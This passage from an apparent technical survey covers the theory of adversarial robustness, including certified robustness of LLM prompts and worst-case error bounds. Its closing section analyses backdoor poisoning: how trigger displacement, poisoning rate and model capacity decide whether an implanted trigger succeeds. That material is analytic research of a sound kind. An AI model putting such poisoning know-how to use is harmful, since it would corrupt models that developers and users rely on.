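In a box with thousands of dimensions, $CV$ could be extremely large. But when the final layer is linear, only the perturbation's component along one direction can change the choice between two given answers, so the box becomes an interval and $CV$ can be moderate.

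The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on tasks the models did well until the prompts changed. A certified prompt is one whose random variants should get the right answer at least 90% of the time. With Chebyshev's inequality, they could certify 8% to 32% of prompts on average, depending on the model and the type of change. They then estimated how much the perturbations shift the model's scores on average and subtracted that shift. This correction raised the range to between 14% and 64%, but usually lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts. With the more conservative Hoeffding inequality, they could certify 0% to 12% before the correction and 2% to 31% after it. In tests, the models answered nearly all variants of the certified prompts correctly.

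The certificate covers a minority of prompts in most cases, but it needs no assumption about how the training data are distributed. The changes to a prompt must be random, because the certificate allows some failures, and an attacker who chooses the worst variant could always pick one of them.

### Why density cannot stop an attacker

In the fifty-spike example, $P$ has density 1 everywhere, but the attacker moves every input to one of 50 points. Those points have probability 0 under $P$, so the density ratio has no finite bound. Even if the attacker scattered the inputs evenly over the bases of the spikes, which have a total length of 0.00005, the density of $Q$ there would be 20,000.

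More generally, if an attacker can move every input into an error region of probability $\varepsilon$, some inputs become at least $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely, as with the rare failure regions earlier. The density-ratio bound is then at least $(1/\varepsilon) \times \varepsilon = 1$. Making the model more accurate reduces $\varepsilon$ but raises this minimum ratio by the same factor, so the bound is still at least 1.

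Limiting the density of the training distribution $P$ does not limit the density of $Q$, the distribution of perturbed inputs, which also depends on how much the perturbation squeezes inputs together. A fixed shift doesn't squeeze them. A rule that compresses an interval to half its length doubles the density there, and an attacker who sends a whole interval to one point makes it infinite. Both can happen even when each input moves only a tiny distance.

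### Concentration of measure

The earlier example of inputs on a sphere showed that spreading the data evenly can even help the attacker in high dimensions. For a Gaussian, a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let $P$ be a standard Gaussian again, let $E$ be an error region of probability $\varepsilon$, and let $E_r$ be the set of all inputs within distance $r$ of $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

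$$P(E_r) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon) + r\big),$$

with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The right-hand side is the same formula as for the shifted Gaussian. If every input moves by the same vector, it gives the *highest* error the model can have. If an attacker can choose a different direction for each input, it gives the *lowest*.

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of the error region, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has length $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$, so an attacker can make at least half of the answers wrong by moving each input by about 4% of its length. Reducing the error from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance within which half the inputs lie, to 4.75.

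The inequality is the same in every dimension, but in one dimension a typical input has a length of about 1, so a move of 2.33 is large. High dimensions also make random moves much less harmful than chosen ones. If the boundary of the error region is flat, a move of length 2.33 in a random direction leaves an error of 1% almost unchanged in 3,072 dimensions, because very little of it points towards the region. In five dimensions, the same move raises the error to about 5%. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the large effect of random changes to prompts, which is that the model's features varied mainly along four or five directions within each task.

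Several researchers have used such inequalities to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) summarise this work in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied inputs spread uniformly over two concentric spheres and proved that any classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable to perturbations that become small relative to the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for distributions whose greatest density is small relative to the uniform density. An upper limit on density is a regularity condition, but here it implies that classifiers are vulnerable, because data that can't be packed into a small region must spread over much of the space.

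Zhang and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether real images satisfy these assumptions. Their analysis uses a generator, a network that turns a random Gaussian vector into an image of a given class. If the generator has Lipschitz constant $L$ near most vectors, an attacker who can change the image by $r$ can change the underlying vector by at least $r/L$. The Gaussian inequality then applies to the vectors. For example, if $r/L = 1$, a classifier with 5% error is right on at most about 75% of inputs under attack.

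The estimated values of $L$ were mostly around 10, so the limit was much less severe for moderate attacks. The table compares this limit with the best accuracy under attack that they achieved by training for robustness. The attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3.

| Generated images | Theoretical limit | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 59% |
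| Ten classes of ImageNet | 80% | 28% |

The limits assume an ordinary error of at least 1.5% on digits and 15% on ImageNet, roughly what the best classifiers achieved. The sampling method underestimates $L$, and a larger $L$ would raise the limits. However, these are upper limits, and there may be no classifier that can reach them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claims of inevitability do not apply to real image distributions, but experiments on generated images cannot establish that.

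The same classifiers were much more accurate against an attack that could use only images the generator can produce, and on the ImageNet classes their accuracy came closer to the theoretical limit. Such images are difficult to search for, so the attack may have missed some that would have succeeded. But if the result is right, these classifiers fail mainly because ordinary attacks move images off the set that the training data cover. Even a perfectly regular density on that set provides no information about images outside it.

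## When does a small average error imply a small error at every point?

With a Lipschitz bound, a large error at one point implies large errors at nearby points, and a lower bound on the density of $P$ ensures that those points have enough probability to raise the average error. Under both bounds, a small enough average error rules out a large error anywhere inside the support.

### From one bad point to a bad ball

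Let $e(x) = |h(x) - f(x)|$ be the model's error at $x$, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $e$, which is at most $L_h + L_f$. Suppose the error equals $M$ at some point. At distance $t$ from that point, the error is at least $M - Lt$, so it stays above $M/2$ inside the ball of radius $M/(2L)$ around it.

Now suppose the density of $P$ is at least $m$ throughout this ball. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $\rho$ has volume $v_d\,\rho^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of the ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, about 3.14 in the plane and about 2.55 in ten dimensions). The ball around the bad point then has probability at least $m\,v_d\,(M/2L)^d$, and the squared error in it is at least $M^2/4$. The mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ can't be smaller than this ball's contribution, so

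$$\varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; \frac{M^2}{4}\; m\,v_d\left(\frac{M}{2L}\right)^{d}.$$

Solving for $M$ gives

$$M \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{L^d\,\varepsilon^2}{m\,v_d}\right)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the perturbation size $r$. It holds at every point in the support, so an input can move any distance as long as it stays inside the support. If the correct answer for the perturbed input is still the original one, $f(x)$, we have to add $L_f r$ to the bound, as before.

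*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proves an inequality with the same exponent for data on a curved surface, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface. For very broad peaks, it instead proves that the worst error is at most a fixed multiple of the root mean squared error.

### The spikes again, and ten dimensions

The model with fifty spikes has a mean squared error of about 0.000017 on uniform inputs, so $m = 1$. If its error had a Lipschitz constant of 10, the bound would be

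$$2\left(\frac{10 \times 0.000017}{2}\right)^{1/3} \approx\; 0.09.$$

With the spikes' actual slope of two million, the same formula gives an error bound of about 5, which guarantees nothing because this model's error can't exceed 1.

The bound is looser than necessary because it counts only the part of the peak above $M/2$. If we integrate over a whole peak with sides of slope $L$, the one-dimensional bound becomes $(1.5\,L\varepsilon^2/m)^{1/3}$, or about 0.063 for $L = 10$. A single triangular spike attains this bound exactly, so we can't improve it without assuming more.

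In ten dimensions, the original formula gives a bound of about 0.74 for the same mean squared error, even with $L = 1$. Halving the bound requires a mean squared error 8 times smaller on a line, but 4,096 times smaller in ten dimensions. To guarantee that the error never exceeds 0.1 in ten dimensions, the mean squared error would have to be about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. If the error does reach 0.1 at some point, it is sure to exceed 0.05 only within a ball of radius 0.05 around that point, which fills about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ of the unit cube. A developer would need roughly 12 trillion random tests for a 95% chance of hitting that ball at least once.

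The earlier additive bound can be smaller than the new one when $r$ is small. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.000017$ and $L = 10$ on a line, it allows an average error of at most 0.004 plus $10r$, which is 0.014 for $r = 0.001$ and 0.504 for $r = 0.05$. The new bound is 0.09 in both cases, so the additive bound is smaller for $r$ below about 0.008. A developer can use whichever is smaller, but only the new bound falls to zero with the average error.

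Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the true mean squared error, which a developer can only estimate. If 10,000 tests gave a measured value of 0.000017, the true value could still be as high as 0.012 under Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, which would raise the bound from 0.09 to 0.79. Inequalities that account for the low variance of the test losses would give a smaller margin.

### Corners and edges

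The derivation assumed that the whole ball lies inside the support. At the end of an interval, only half of it does. If at least a share $\alpha$ of every such ball lies inside the support, we can replace $v_d$ by $\alpha v_d$:

$$M \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{L^d\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha\,m\,v_d}\right)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, the bound of 0.09 becomes 0.11. At a corner of the ten-dimensional unit cube, only one part in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of a small ball is inside the cube, and the bound of 0.74 becomes about 1.3. In high dimensions, the ball often extends outside the cube. The bound of 0.74 uses a ball of radius 0.37, and only about one in 700,000 points in the cube is at least that far from every face.

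In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, Zhao and Wan (2023) make the same assumption about $\alpha$ and call it a restriction on the shape of corners. Some supports violate it. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the region between the horizontal axis and the curve $y = x^2$, for $x$ from 0 to 1. The density is 3 everywhere in the region, but the region narrows to a point at the origin. The part within a small distance $\rho$ of the origin has an area of about $\rho^3/3$, whereas the full disc has an area of $\pi\rho^2$. As $\rho$ shrinks, the fraction of the disc inside the support goes to zero, so no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the assumption.

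### Why neither assumption is enough alone

The fifty spikes show that without a Lipschitz limit on the model, the average error can be small while the error at some points is large. This can happen even with a constant model if the true function is irregular. If $f$ is 1 on an interval of length 0.00001 and 0 elsewhere, and the model outputs 0 everywhere, the mean squared error is 0.00001 but the worst error is 1.

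To see why density matters, suppose the slope is still 10 but $P$ has a density of only 0.002 on the interval from 0 to 0.1. Let the model's error rise at that slope from 0 at each end of the interval to 0.5 in the middle, and be zero elsewhere. The mean squared error is again about 0.000017, but the worst error is now 0.5. As the density on the interval approaches zero, so does the mean squared error, while the worst error stays at 0.5.

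Zhao and Wan reach the same conclusion in a different setting, where an attacker changes up to $q$ of the $N$ training labels. Their method estimates the function from nearby labels and limits the influence of outliers. For the average error, they can drop the lower limit on density and still get a useful, though sometimes weaker, bound. For the worst-case error, they state that the lower limit cannot be relaxed, because the attacker can concentrate on a region with few examples. In the example above, a training set of 10,000 would contain about two examples between 0 and 0.1. An attacker who changed both labels would leave no unaltered labels there, so the only bound on the error would be the range of possible answers.

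Density can sometimes fall to zero without such severe consequences. Let $P$ have density $2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the error fall from a peak of $M$ at $x = 0$ with slope $L$. The mean squared error is then at least $M^4/(6L^2)$, so for $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.000017$, the error at 0 is at most about 0.32. With uniform inputs, the same calculation at the end of the interval gives 0.08. The bound is four times as large when the density falls to zero, but it still goes to zero with the average error. The guarantee fails completely when there is no limit on how thin the data can be around a point. Zhao and Wan's impossibility remark concerns guarantees that must hold without such a limit.

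A Lipschitz condition, which limits a function's slope, can also help repair an estimate distorted by false labels. In one example, 2,000 of 10,000 training labels were false and concentrated around two points, and the first estimate had large spikes there. Replacing it with the closest function of limited slope, measured by average absolute distance, removed the spikes. The proof first bounds the average absolute error caused by the false labels, then uses the slope limit to convert that bound into bounds on squared and worst-case error.

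A limit on the average slope can also be enough, at least when the input is a single number. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, bound the worst-case error of a fitted curve by combining its mean squared error with the mean squared error of its slope. They too study false training labels and assume a density bounded away from zero. With a million examples and at most about 250 false labels, their rates are about 0.004 for the root mean squared error and 0.016 for the worst-case error, ignoring constants. The difference is partly due to the limits of their proof, since their lower bound on the worst-case error leaves room for improvement.

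### The best possible error under attack

The inequality applies to any model, regardless of how it was produced. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang determine how small the error under attack could be if we were free to choose the learning method. Their result covers inputs in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ under conditions that closely resemble those above. They assume that the density lies between two positive constants and that the noise in the training labels has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

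The true function must satisfy a Hölder condition with smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta$ up to 1, this means that for some constant $C$,

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \;\le\; C\,\|x - z\|^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller $\beta$ allows steeper local changes. For example, $\sqrt{x}$ has infinite slope at 0 but satisfies the condition with $\beta = 1/2$. For $\beta$ above 1, the function also has bounded derivatives, and the condition limits how quickly the highest-order one can change.

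Peng and Yang's proof splits the error against the original answer into two parts:

$$\hat f(x') - f(x) \;=\; [\hat f(x') - f(x')] + [f(x') - f(x)].$$

The left-hand bracket is the estimator's error at $x'$. Because the attacker chooses $x'$, we have to bound the largest such error in the neighbourhood of each input. The right-hand bracket is how much the true function varies within the attacker's reach. It doesn't depend on the estimator, and the Hölder condition limits it to the order of $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$.

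The theorem gives the smallest error that any method can guarantee over all problems satisfying the conditions. For the root mean squared error under attack, up to constants that don't depend on $n$ or $r$, it is

$$r^{\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The term in $n$ is the usual best rate without an attacker. It dominates for small $r$, so very small attacks don't change the rate. The term in $r$ takes over at a critical size of $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta$ up to 1 and $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for larger $\beta$. With a million training examples and all constants set to 1, the figures are:

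| Smoothness $\beta$ | Dimension | Error without an attack | Critical perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The critical size is largest at $\beta = 1$. When $\beta$ is below 1, the function is rougher and can change a lot over a short distance, so even a small perturbation can add substantial error. When $\beta$ is above 1, a perturbation can still change the answer in proportion to $r$, but the function is easier to estimate, so a smaller perturbation is enough to match the estimation error. In ten dimensions, a perturbation of 0.3 makes little difference to the rate because the error is already about 0.3 without it, so the larger critical sizes there aren't a sign of robustness.

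### How the estimator works

A rough calculation for $\beta = 1$ explains the rate. The simple estimator from earlier averages the labels of all training examples within a distance $h$ of the point being predicted. The true answers at those examples differ from the true answer at that point by an amount of order $h$. Label noise adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, because the average contains about $nh^d$ labels. The two errors are equal when $h^{d+2} = 1/n$, which gives $h = n^{-1/(d+2)}$.

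With a million examples in one dimension, $h$ is 0.01 and each average contains about 10,000 labels. With the same number of examples in ten dimensions, $h$ is 0.32 and each average contains about ten labels.

Peng and Yang's estimator divides the cube into small cells and fits one polynomial for each cell to the examples near its centre. Using that polynomial throughout the cell limits isolated spikes. The usual neighbourhood size is best for small attacks, but once $r$ exceeds that size, the neighbourhood should grow in proportion to $r$. They also describe a version that doesn't require $\beta$ or $r$ to be known. It picks the largest neighbourhood whose estimate agrees, within the noise, with those from all smaller ones, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

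### The error at the worst point

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, consider the largest error over all inputs instead of an average. As with the average, the result is the best worst-case error without an attacker, plus a term for the variation of the true function. For smoothness $\beta$, $n$ examples and $d$ input dimensions, the first term becomes $(\log n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. With a million examples and $\beta = 1$, this is about 0.024 in one dimension and 0.39 in ten, so requiring accuracy at every point increases the best method's error only a little.

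The general inequality gives a much looser bound. On a line, a root mean squared error of 0.01 gives a worst-case bound of about 0.05, again ignoring constants. The bound is looser because it must hold even for a model whose error is all in a single peak, while a well-designed estimator spreads its error out.

Their analysis also shows why the variation term is unavoidable when the target is the original answer. Suppose $f(x) = x$ and the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.1. If a model receives the input 0.5, the original input could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and so could the correct answer. The best output is the midpoint, 0.5, which may be wrong by 0.1. More data wouldn't help, because this holds even if $f$ is known exactly. If $f$ jumps from 0 to 1, the unavoidable error near the jump is 0.5 for every positive $r$.

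If the target is instead the true answer at the new input, $f(x')$, the variation term disappears. An estimator that is accurate at every point of the support is also accurate wherever the attacker moves the input.

The midpoint rule is a practical defence that takes any estimate of $f$, finds the estimate's largest and smallest values within the attacker's reach, and outputs their average. In a simulation with 200 training examples and a cone-shaped true function, this reduced the worst-case error under attack from 0.0273 to 0.0221. A more familiar remedy, a penalty on the slopes of the local fits, reduced it only to 0.0271. Peng and Yang explain that this penalty controls how much each local fit varies but not how much neighbouring fits differ.

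The direction of the perturbation matters if the function is smoother in some directions than in others. If $\beta = 1$ along one axis and $\beta = 1/2$ along another, a move of 0.01 can change its value by about 0.01 along the first and about 0.1 along the second.

### From the best estimator to trained networks

These theorems don't cover perturbations that move inputs outside the support of $P$. The rates also get worse quickly with dimension. For $\beta = 1$ in ten dimensions, reducing the error from 0.32 to 0.01 would require increasing the number of examples from a million to $10^{24}$, unless the data vary in far fewer directions than the inputs have coordinates.

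The theorems also describe the best estimator, and a neural network trained in the usual way may be much worse. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training reaches the optimal rate. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to methods closer to neural networks. It gives the best rate under attack for Sobolev spaces, which limit a function's derivatives on average instead of at every point. Kernel ridge regression attains this rate with an added step that projects the fitted function onto the allowed class.

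*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for deep ReLU networks themselves. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so researchers usually bound it by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. This product can be far too high. For a small network in the paper whose output rises and then falls with slope 1, the product is 2. Feeding the network's output back through it 20 times leaves the function unchanged, but the product grows to about a million. The paper's replacement bound accounts for pairs of units that can never be active at the same time, and gives exactly 1 in both cases.

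They then fit a network by minimising its squared error plus a penalty on this improved product. For sufficiently smooth true functions, the mean squared error falls at the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor. The expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the network gets deeper and the training set grows. In their simulations, the penalised networks were less sensitive to input changes than unpenalised ones and about as accurate. If the density of $P$ also has a positive lower bound, the inequality at the start of this section implies that such a network's largest error at any point goes to zero, although slowly in high dimensions. But the theorem concerns the network that minimises the penalised error, and gradient descent may not find it.

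Ordinary training, by contrast, often continues until the network fits every training label almost exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies all methods that do this. Some of them still have the best possible mean squared error on $P$. If the labels are noisy, such a method has to reproduce the noise at each training point, but it can return to a good estimate a tiny distance away. The result looks much like the model with fifty spikes, but it has a spike at every training point, and the height of each spike is the noise in that label.

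An attacker can then move an input to the training point within reach that has the noisiest label. Suppose a million training examples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and inputs can move by 0.001. About 2,000 training points are within reach, and if the noise is normally distributed, the largest error among their labels is typically about 3.6 standard deviations. With only 10,000 examples, about 20 points would be within reach, and the largest error would be about 2.2 standard deviations. More data therefore makes these methods less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

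Fitting noisy labels exactly also breaks the Lipschitz condition. Neighbouring training points in this example are about a millionth apart, so if their labels differ by 0.1 because of noise, the fitted function needs a slope of around 100,000 between them. Stopping training before the fit is exact avoids this if the remaining training errors are large enough to account for most of the noise.

The result plausibly explains part of why accurate networks can be fragile, but it depends on noisy labels and on training points within the attacker's reach. Without label noise, the extra error disappears. On a line with a million examples, a move of one millionth is enough to reach a training point from most inputs. With the same number of examples in ten dimensions, the nearest training point is typically at least 0.23 away, so an attacker limited to much smaller moves can't exploit most of these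 spikes.

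## What happens when the training data contain a trigger?

Someone who can alter the training data can teach a model to make a particular error whenever an input contains the trigger, whereas noisy labels cause errors at random places. Goldwasser and colleagues defined a backdoor as the deliberate selection of one model among many accurate ones, and altering the training data is one way to do this. Altering the data also changes the distribution that the training examples come from, and therefore which inputs an in-distribution bound covers.

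### A valid bound for the wrong answer

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean examples and $Q$ the distribution of triggered ones. To draw from $Q$, we take an input $x$ from $P$, move it by a fixed displacement $v$, and set its label to 0 whatever the right answer was. If each training example carries the trigger with probability $\rho$, the training data come from the mixture

$$M = (1-\rho)\,P + \rho\,Q.$$

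A model's average error on $M$ is the same mixture of its average errors on $P$ and $Q$. Errors can't be negative, so

$$\text{err}_P(h) \le \frac{\text{err}_M(h)}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{err}_Q(h) \le \frac{\text{err}_M(h)}{\rho}.$$

The second inequality is the density-ratio bound again, because no example is more than $1/\rho$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $M$. An in-distribution bound for $M$, multiplied by $1/\rho$, therefore also holds for triggered inputs.

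But $\text{err}_Q$ compares the model's answer with the altered label, so a small value means that the model nearly always gives the label the attacker wanted. Suppose $\rho$ is 1% and a model makes no errors on 10,000 fresh examples from $M$. With 95% confidence, its error on $M$ is below about 0.03%. This bound is valid, and it implies that the model's error on clean inputs is also below about 0.03% and that it gives label 0 to at least 97% of triggered inputs, even though the right answer for many of them is 1.

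With fewer altered examples, the guarantee gets weaker. The same error-free test guarantees the altered response on only 70% of triggered inputs if $\rho$ is 0.1%, and on none if $\rho$ is 0.01%. A test set of 10,000 contains about 100 triggered examples when $\rho$ is 1%, but only about 10 at 0.1% and 1 at 0.01%. The weaker guarantee does not show that the model ignores the trigger. If the developer tests only on clean data, the result limits $\text{err}_P$ but not how the model responds to the trigger.

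### Overlap between clean and displaced inputs

This argument requires a model with a small error on $M$, which may not exist if displaced inputs land among clean ones. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ with the right answer 1 everywhere, and let 10% of the examples move to the right and get label 0. If they move by 2, a model can output 1 on $[0, 1]$ and 0 on $[2, 3]$ and make no errors. If they move by 0.5, half of them land between 0.5 and 1, where 90% of the examples are clean, so the best estimate of the probability of label 1 there is 0.9. That estimate is off by 0.1 on half of the clean inputs and by 0.9 on half of the triggered ones, so the average error is 0.05 on clean inputs and 0.45 on triggered ones, and more data wouldn't reduce either.

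Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove a general version for two classes and a learner that estimates the probability of label 1. They assume that the density of each class never rises along a straight line away from the class mean, as is true of Gaussian data, for example. They also assume that the loss, as a function of the estimate, satisfies a Hölder condition with constant $C$ and an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. For absolute error, $C$ and $a$ are both 1.

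Let $r_M$ be the model's average loss on $M$, measured against the best possible estimate for $M$. Let $T$ be the probability that a clean input lies more than $\|v\|/4$ from its class mean, measured along the displacement, for whichever class makes this larger. If the displacement is at least four times as long as the gap between the class means in the same direction, then

$$\text{err}_P \le \frac{r_M}{1-\rho} + C\left(\frac{T}{1-\rho}\right)^{a}, \qquad \text{err}_Q \le \frac{r_M}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{T}{\rho}\right)^{a}.$$

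The first term in each bound is the change of measure from the mixture. The second accounts for overlap between clean and displaced inputs. If few clean inputs lie far from their class mean in the direction of the displacement, few displaced inputs land where clean ones are common.

Suppose $\rho$ is 5%, the loss is absolute error, $r_M$ is negligible, and the clean data are normal with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ along the displacement in both classes. For a displacement of $12\sigma$, $T$ is 0.0027, and the bounds are about 0.003 on clean inputs and 0.054 on triggered ones. For $8\sigma$, the bound on triggered inputs is 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing. The factor of one quarter makes the result conservative, since at $8\sigma$ only about one clean input in 30,000 lies beyond the midpoint between the clean and displaced means.

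Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, for which they assume that the loss is at least a multiple of the $b$-th power of the estimate's error, for some $b \ge 1$. With positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$\text{err}_P \ge C_1(\rho\,g)^{b} - C_2\,r_M^{a/b}, \qquad \text{err}_Q \ge C_1\big((1-\rho)\,g\big)^{b} - C_2\,r_M^{a/b}.$$

Here $g$ is the smallest density of class 1 within a fixed distance of the point $m - v$, where $m$ is the mean of class 1. The trigger moves a clean input at that point exactly to $m$. So $g$ measures how many examples with the altered label end up among the most typical members of class 1. The factors $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ are the same as in the uniform example, where the errors of 0.05 and 0.45 have a ratio of 1 to 9. For many standard learning methods, $r_M$ goes to zero as the training set grows, but $g$ does not change, so overlap puts a lower bound on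 both errors.

### Gaussian data and data on a subspace

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples $n$ grows with $\rho$ fixed, both errors stay within a constant multiple of the error of a model trained on clean data. If the clean model's error falls like $n^{-\gamma}$ and the mixture is no harder to learn than the clean data, the overlap must fall as fast as $n^{-\gamma}$. The tail of a normal distribution at distance $t$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, so for Gaussian data the squared length of the displacement must grow in proportion to $\log n$. The attack fails by this definition if the squared length is below one multiple of $\log n$, and succeeds if it is above a larger multiple.

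Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles $\log n$, which raises the required length by about 41%. The requirement gets stricter only because the clean model used for comparison improves with more data. The overlap caused by a displacement of a given length does not change.

If the clean inputs instead have no spread in some direction, as when they lie on a flat subspace, any displacement in that direction works as a trigger, however short. The earlier model $x_1 + 1{,}000\,x_2$ was similarly unconstrained off its line segment, because every clean example lay on the segment.

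This result does not guarantee success on a particular training set, because its definition of success is asymptotic and allows any constant multiple, including a very large one, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. A model must also be steep to respond to a short displacement. As at a boundary where the label jumps, a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ that should output 1 at $x$ and 0 at $x + v$ has errors at those two points that add up to at least $1 - L\|v\|$. With $L = 10$ and a displacement of 0.01, the sum is at least 0.9, so the model can't be accurate on clean inputs and also respond to the trigger. The theorem avoids this by holding the displacement fixed while $n$ grows and by assuming that the mixture is as easy to learn as the clean data.

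A small simulation agrees with the theory. Wang and colleagues drew 100 training examples from two Gaussian classes in the plane, with means 6 apart and variances of 3 and 0.5 along the two axes, and altered 20% of them. They tried displacements of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles, fitted each dataset by kernel smoothing (a weighted average of nearby labels), and repeated everything 20 times. Longer displacements lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, with the triggered error measured against the altered label. The triggered error varied a lot with the angle, as expected from the overlap term, while the clean error was fairly stable.

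### The number of altered examples

These bounds get worse as $\rho$ shrinks, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a vanishing share of altered examples. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had already shown that such an attack can succeed in some linear problems. They assume that some classifier in the learner's class is always right, that the trigger never changes the right answer for inputs from $P$, and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors.

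Whether a backdoor is possible then depends on what they call memorization capacity. A class of classifiers can memorize a collection of non-overlapping sets of inputs if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it contains a classifier that gives those labels and is still right on clean data with probability 1. The capacity is the largest number of sets the class can memorize. It resembles the VC dimension, but it counts only the freedom that remains after the classifier has learned the clean data perfectly. In their framework, a backdoor requires a capacity above zero.

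For example, suppose the classifiers are straight lines in the plane, and clean inputs have positive density throughout a disc that the true boundary crosses. Any other line would misclassify part of the disc, so only one classifier is right on the clean data, and the capacity is zero. If the clean inputs instead lie on a segment that crosses the boundary, the line can rotate around the crossing point without misclassifying them. Inputs off the segment can get either label, so the capacity is at least 1.

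A linear classifier therefore has no spare capacity when the density is positive in every direction. More flexible models also need a limit on the Lipschitz constant of their error. With that limit and a positive lower bound on the density, a model with a small enough average error on clean data can have a backdoor only outside the support, by the inequality in the previous section.

When the clean data lie in a subspace and the displacement leads out of it, Manoj and Blum show that the number of altered examples needed is of the order of

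$$\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate of the trigger and $\delta$ the probability that the attack fails altogether. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. The altered examples are themselves a random sample of triggered inputs, so a classifier that fits them all generalises to other triggered inputs, just as fitting the clean examples generalises to clean ones. For linear classifiers in 100 dimensions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,000 altered examples if we ignore constants. That is roughly 9% of the data if there are 10,000 clean examples and 0.1% if there are a million. More clean data doesn't dilute the trigger, because the clean data contain no evidence against it.

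Peinemann and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, a single altered example can be enough for linear models and for ReLU networks.

Manoj and Blum also describe a linear problem in which a limit on the Lipschitz constant interferes with the backdoor. The score $w \cdot x$ has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|$. Suppose the clean classes are separable with margin $\gamma$, the trigger moves an input by at most $\gamma$, and the learner allows only weights with $\|w\| \le 1/\gamma$. The trigger can then change a score by at most 1. But fitting the backdoor without loss requires a change of at least 2, because clean examples must score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary and triggered ones at least 1 on the other side. With enough examples of both kinds, no allowed classifier fits the training set without loss, and a learner who expected a perfect fit would notice the failure.

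### Why a stronger trigger can have less effect

In Wang and colleagues' theory, the trigger is the same in training and in use, and a longer displacement makes it more effective. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the trigger's strength in use and vary only its strength in training. They study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, trained on two Gaussian classes. The number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, as a rough model of modern high-dimensional data. A fixed share of the training examples are negative-class examples that carry the trigger with strength $s$ and are labeled positive.

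The trigger's effect in use depends on the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the features that separate the classes, this weight is approximately

$$\frac{A\,s}{B + D\,s^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive and don't depend on $s$. It rises with $s$ at first, peaks, and then falls towards zero. At twice the peak strength it is 80% of its maximum, and at ten times the peak strength about 20%.

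A weak training trigger contributes little to the score, so putting weight on it does little to reduce the training loss. A very strong one is easy to fit with a small weight, because the weight is multiplied by $s$. If $s$ is 100, a weight of 0.01 adds 1 to the score of an altered training example. The trigger is much weaker in use, so the same weight hardly changes the answer. For logistic loss, the weight goes to zero as $s$ grows, at a rate of at most about $\log s / s$.

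Accuracy on clean data, however, keeps rising with $s$. Apart from the trigger, the altered examples look like the negative class but have the positive label, so they pull the classifier away from the right rule. When the trigger is strong, the classifier can fit them by putting weight on the trigger's direction, leaving its other weights nearly unchanged. Flynn and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to estimation noise that remains when dimensions and examples are comparable in number. This noise does not appear in a theory that assumes far more examples than dimensions.

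### When the trigger appears with only one class

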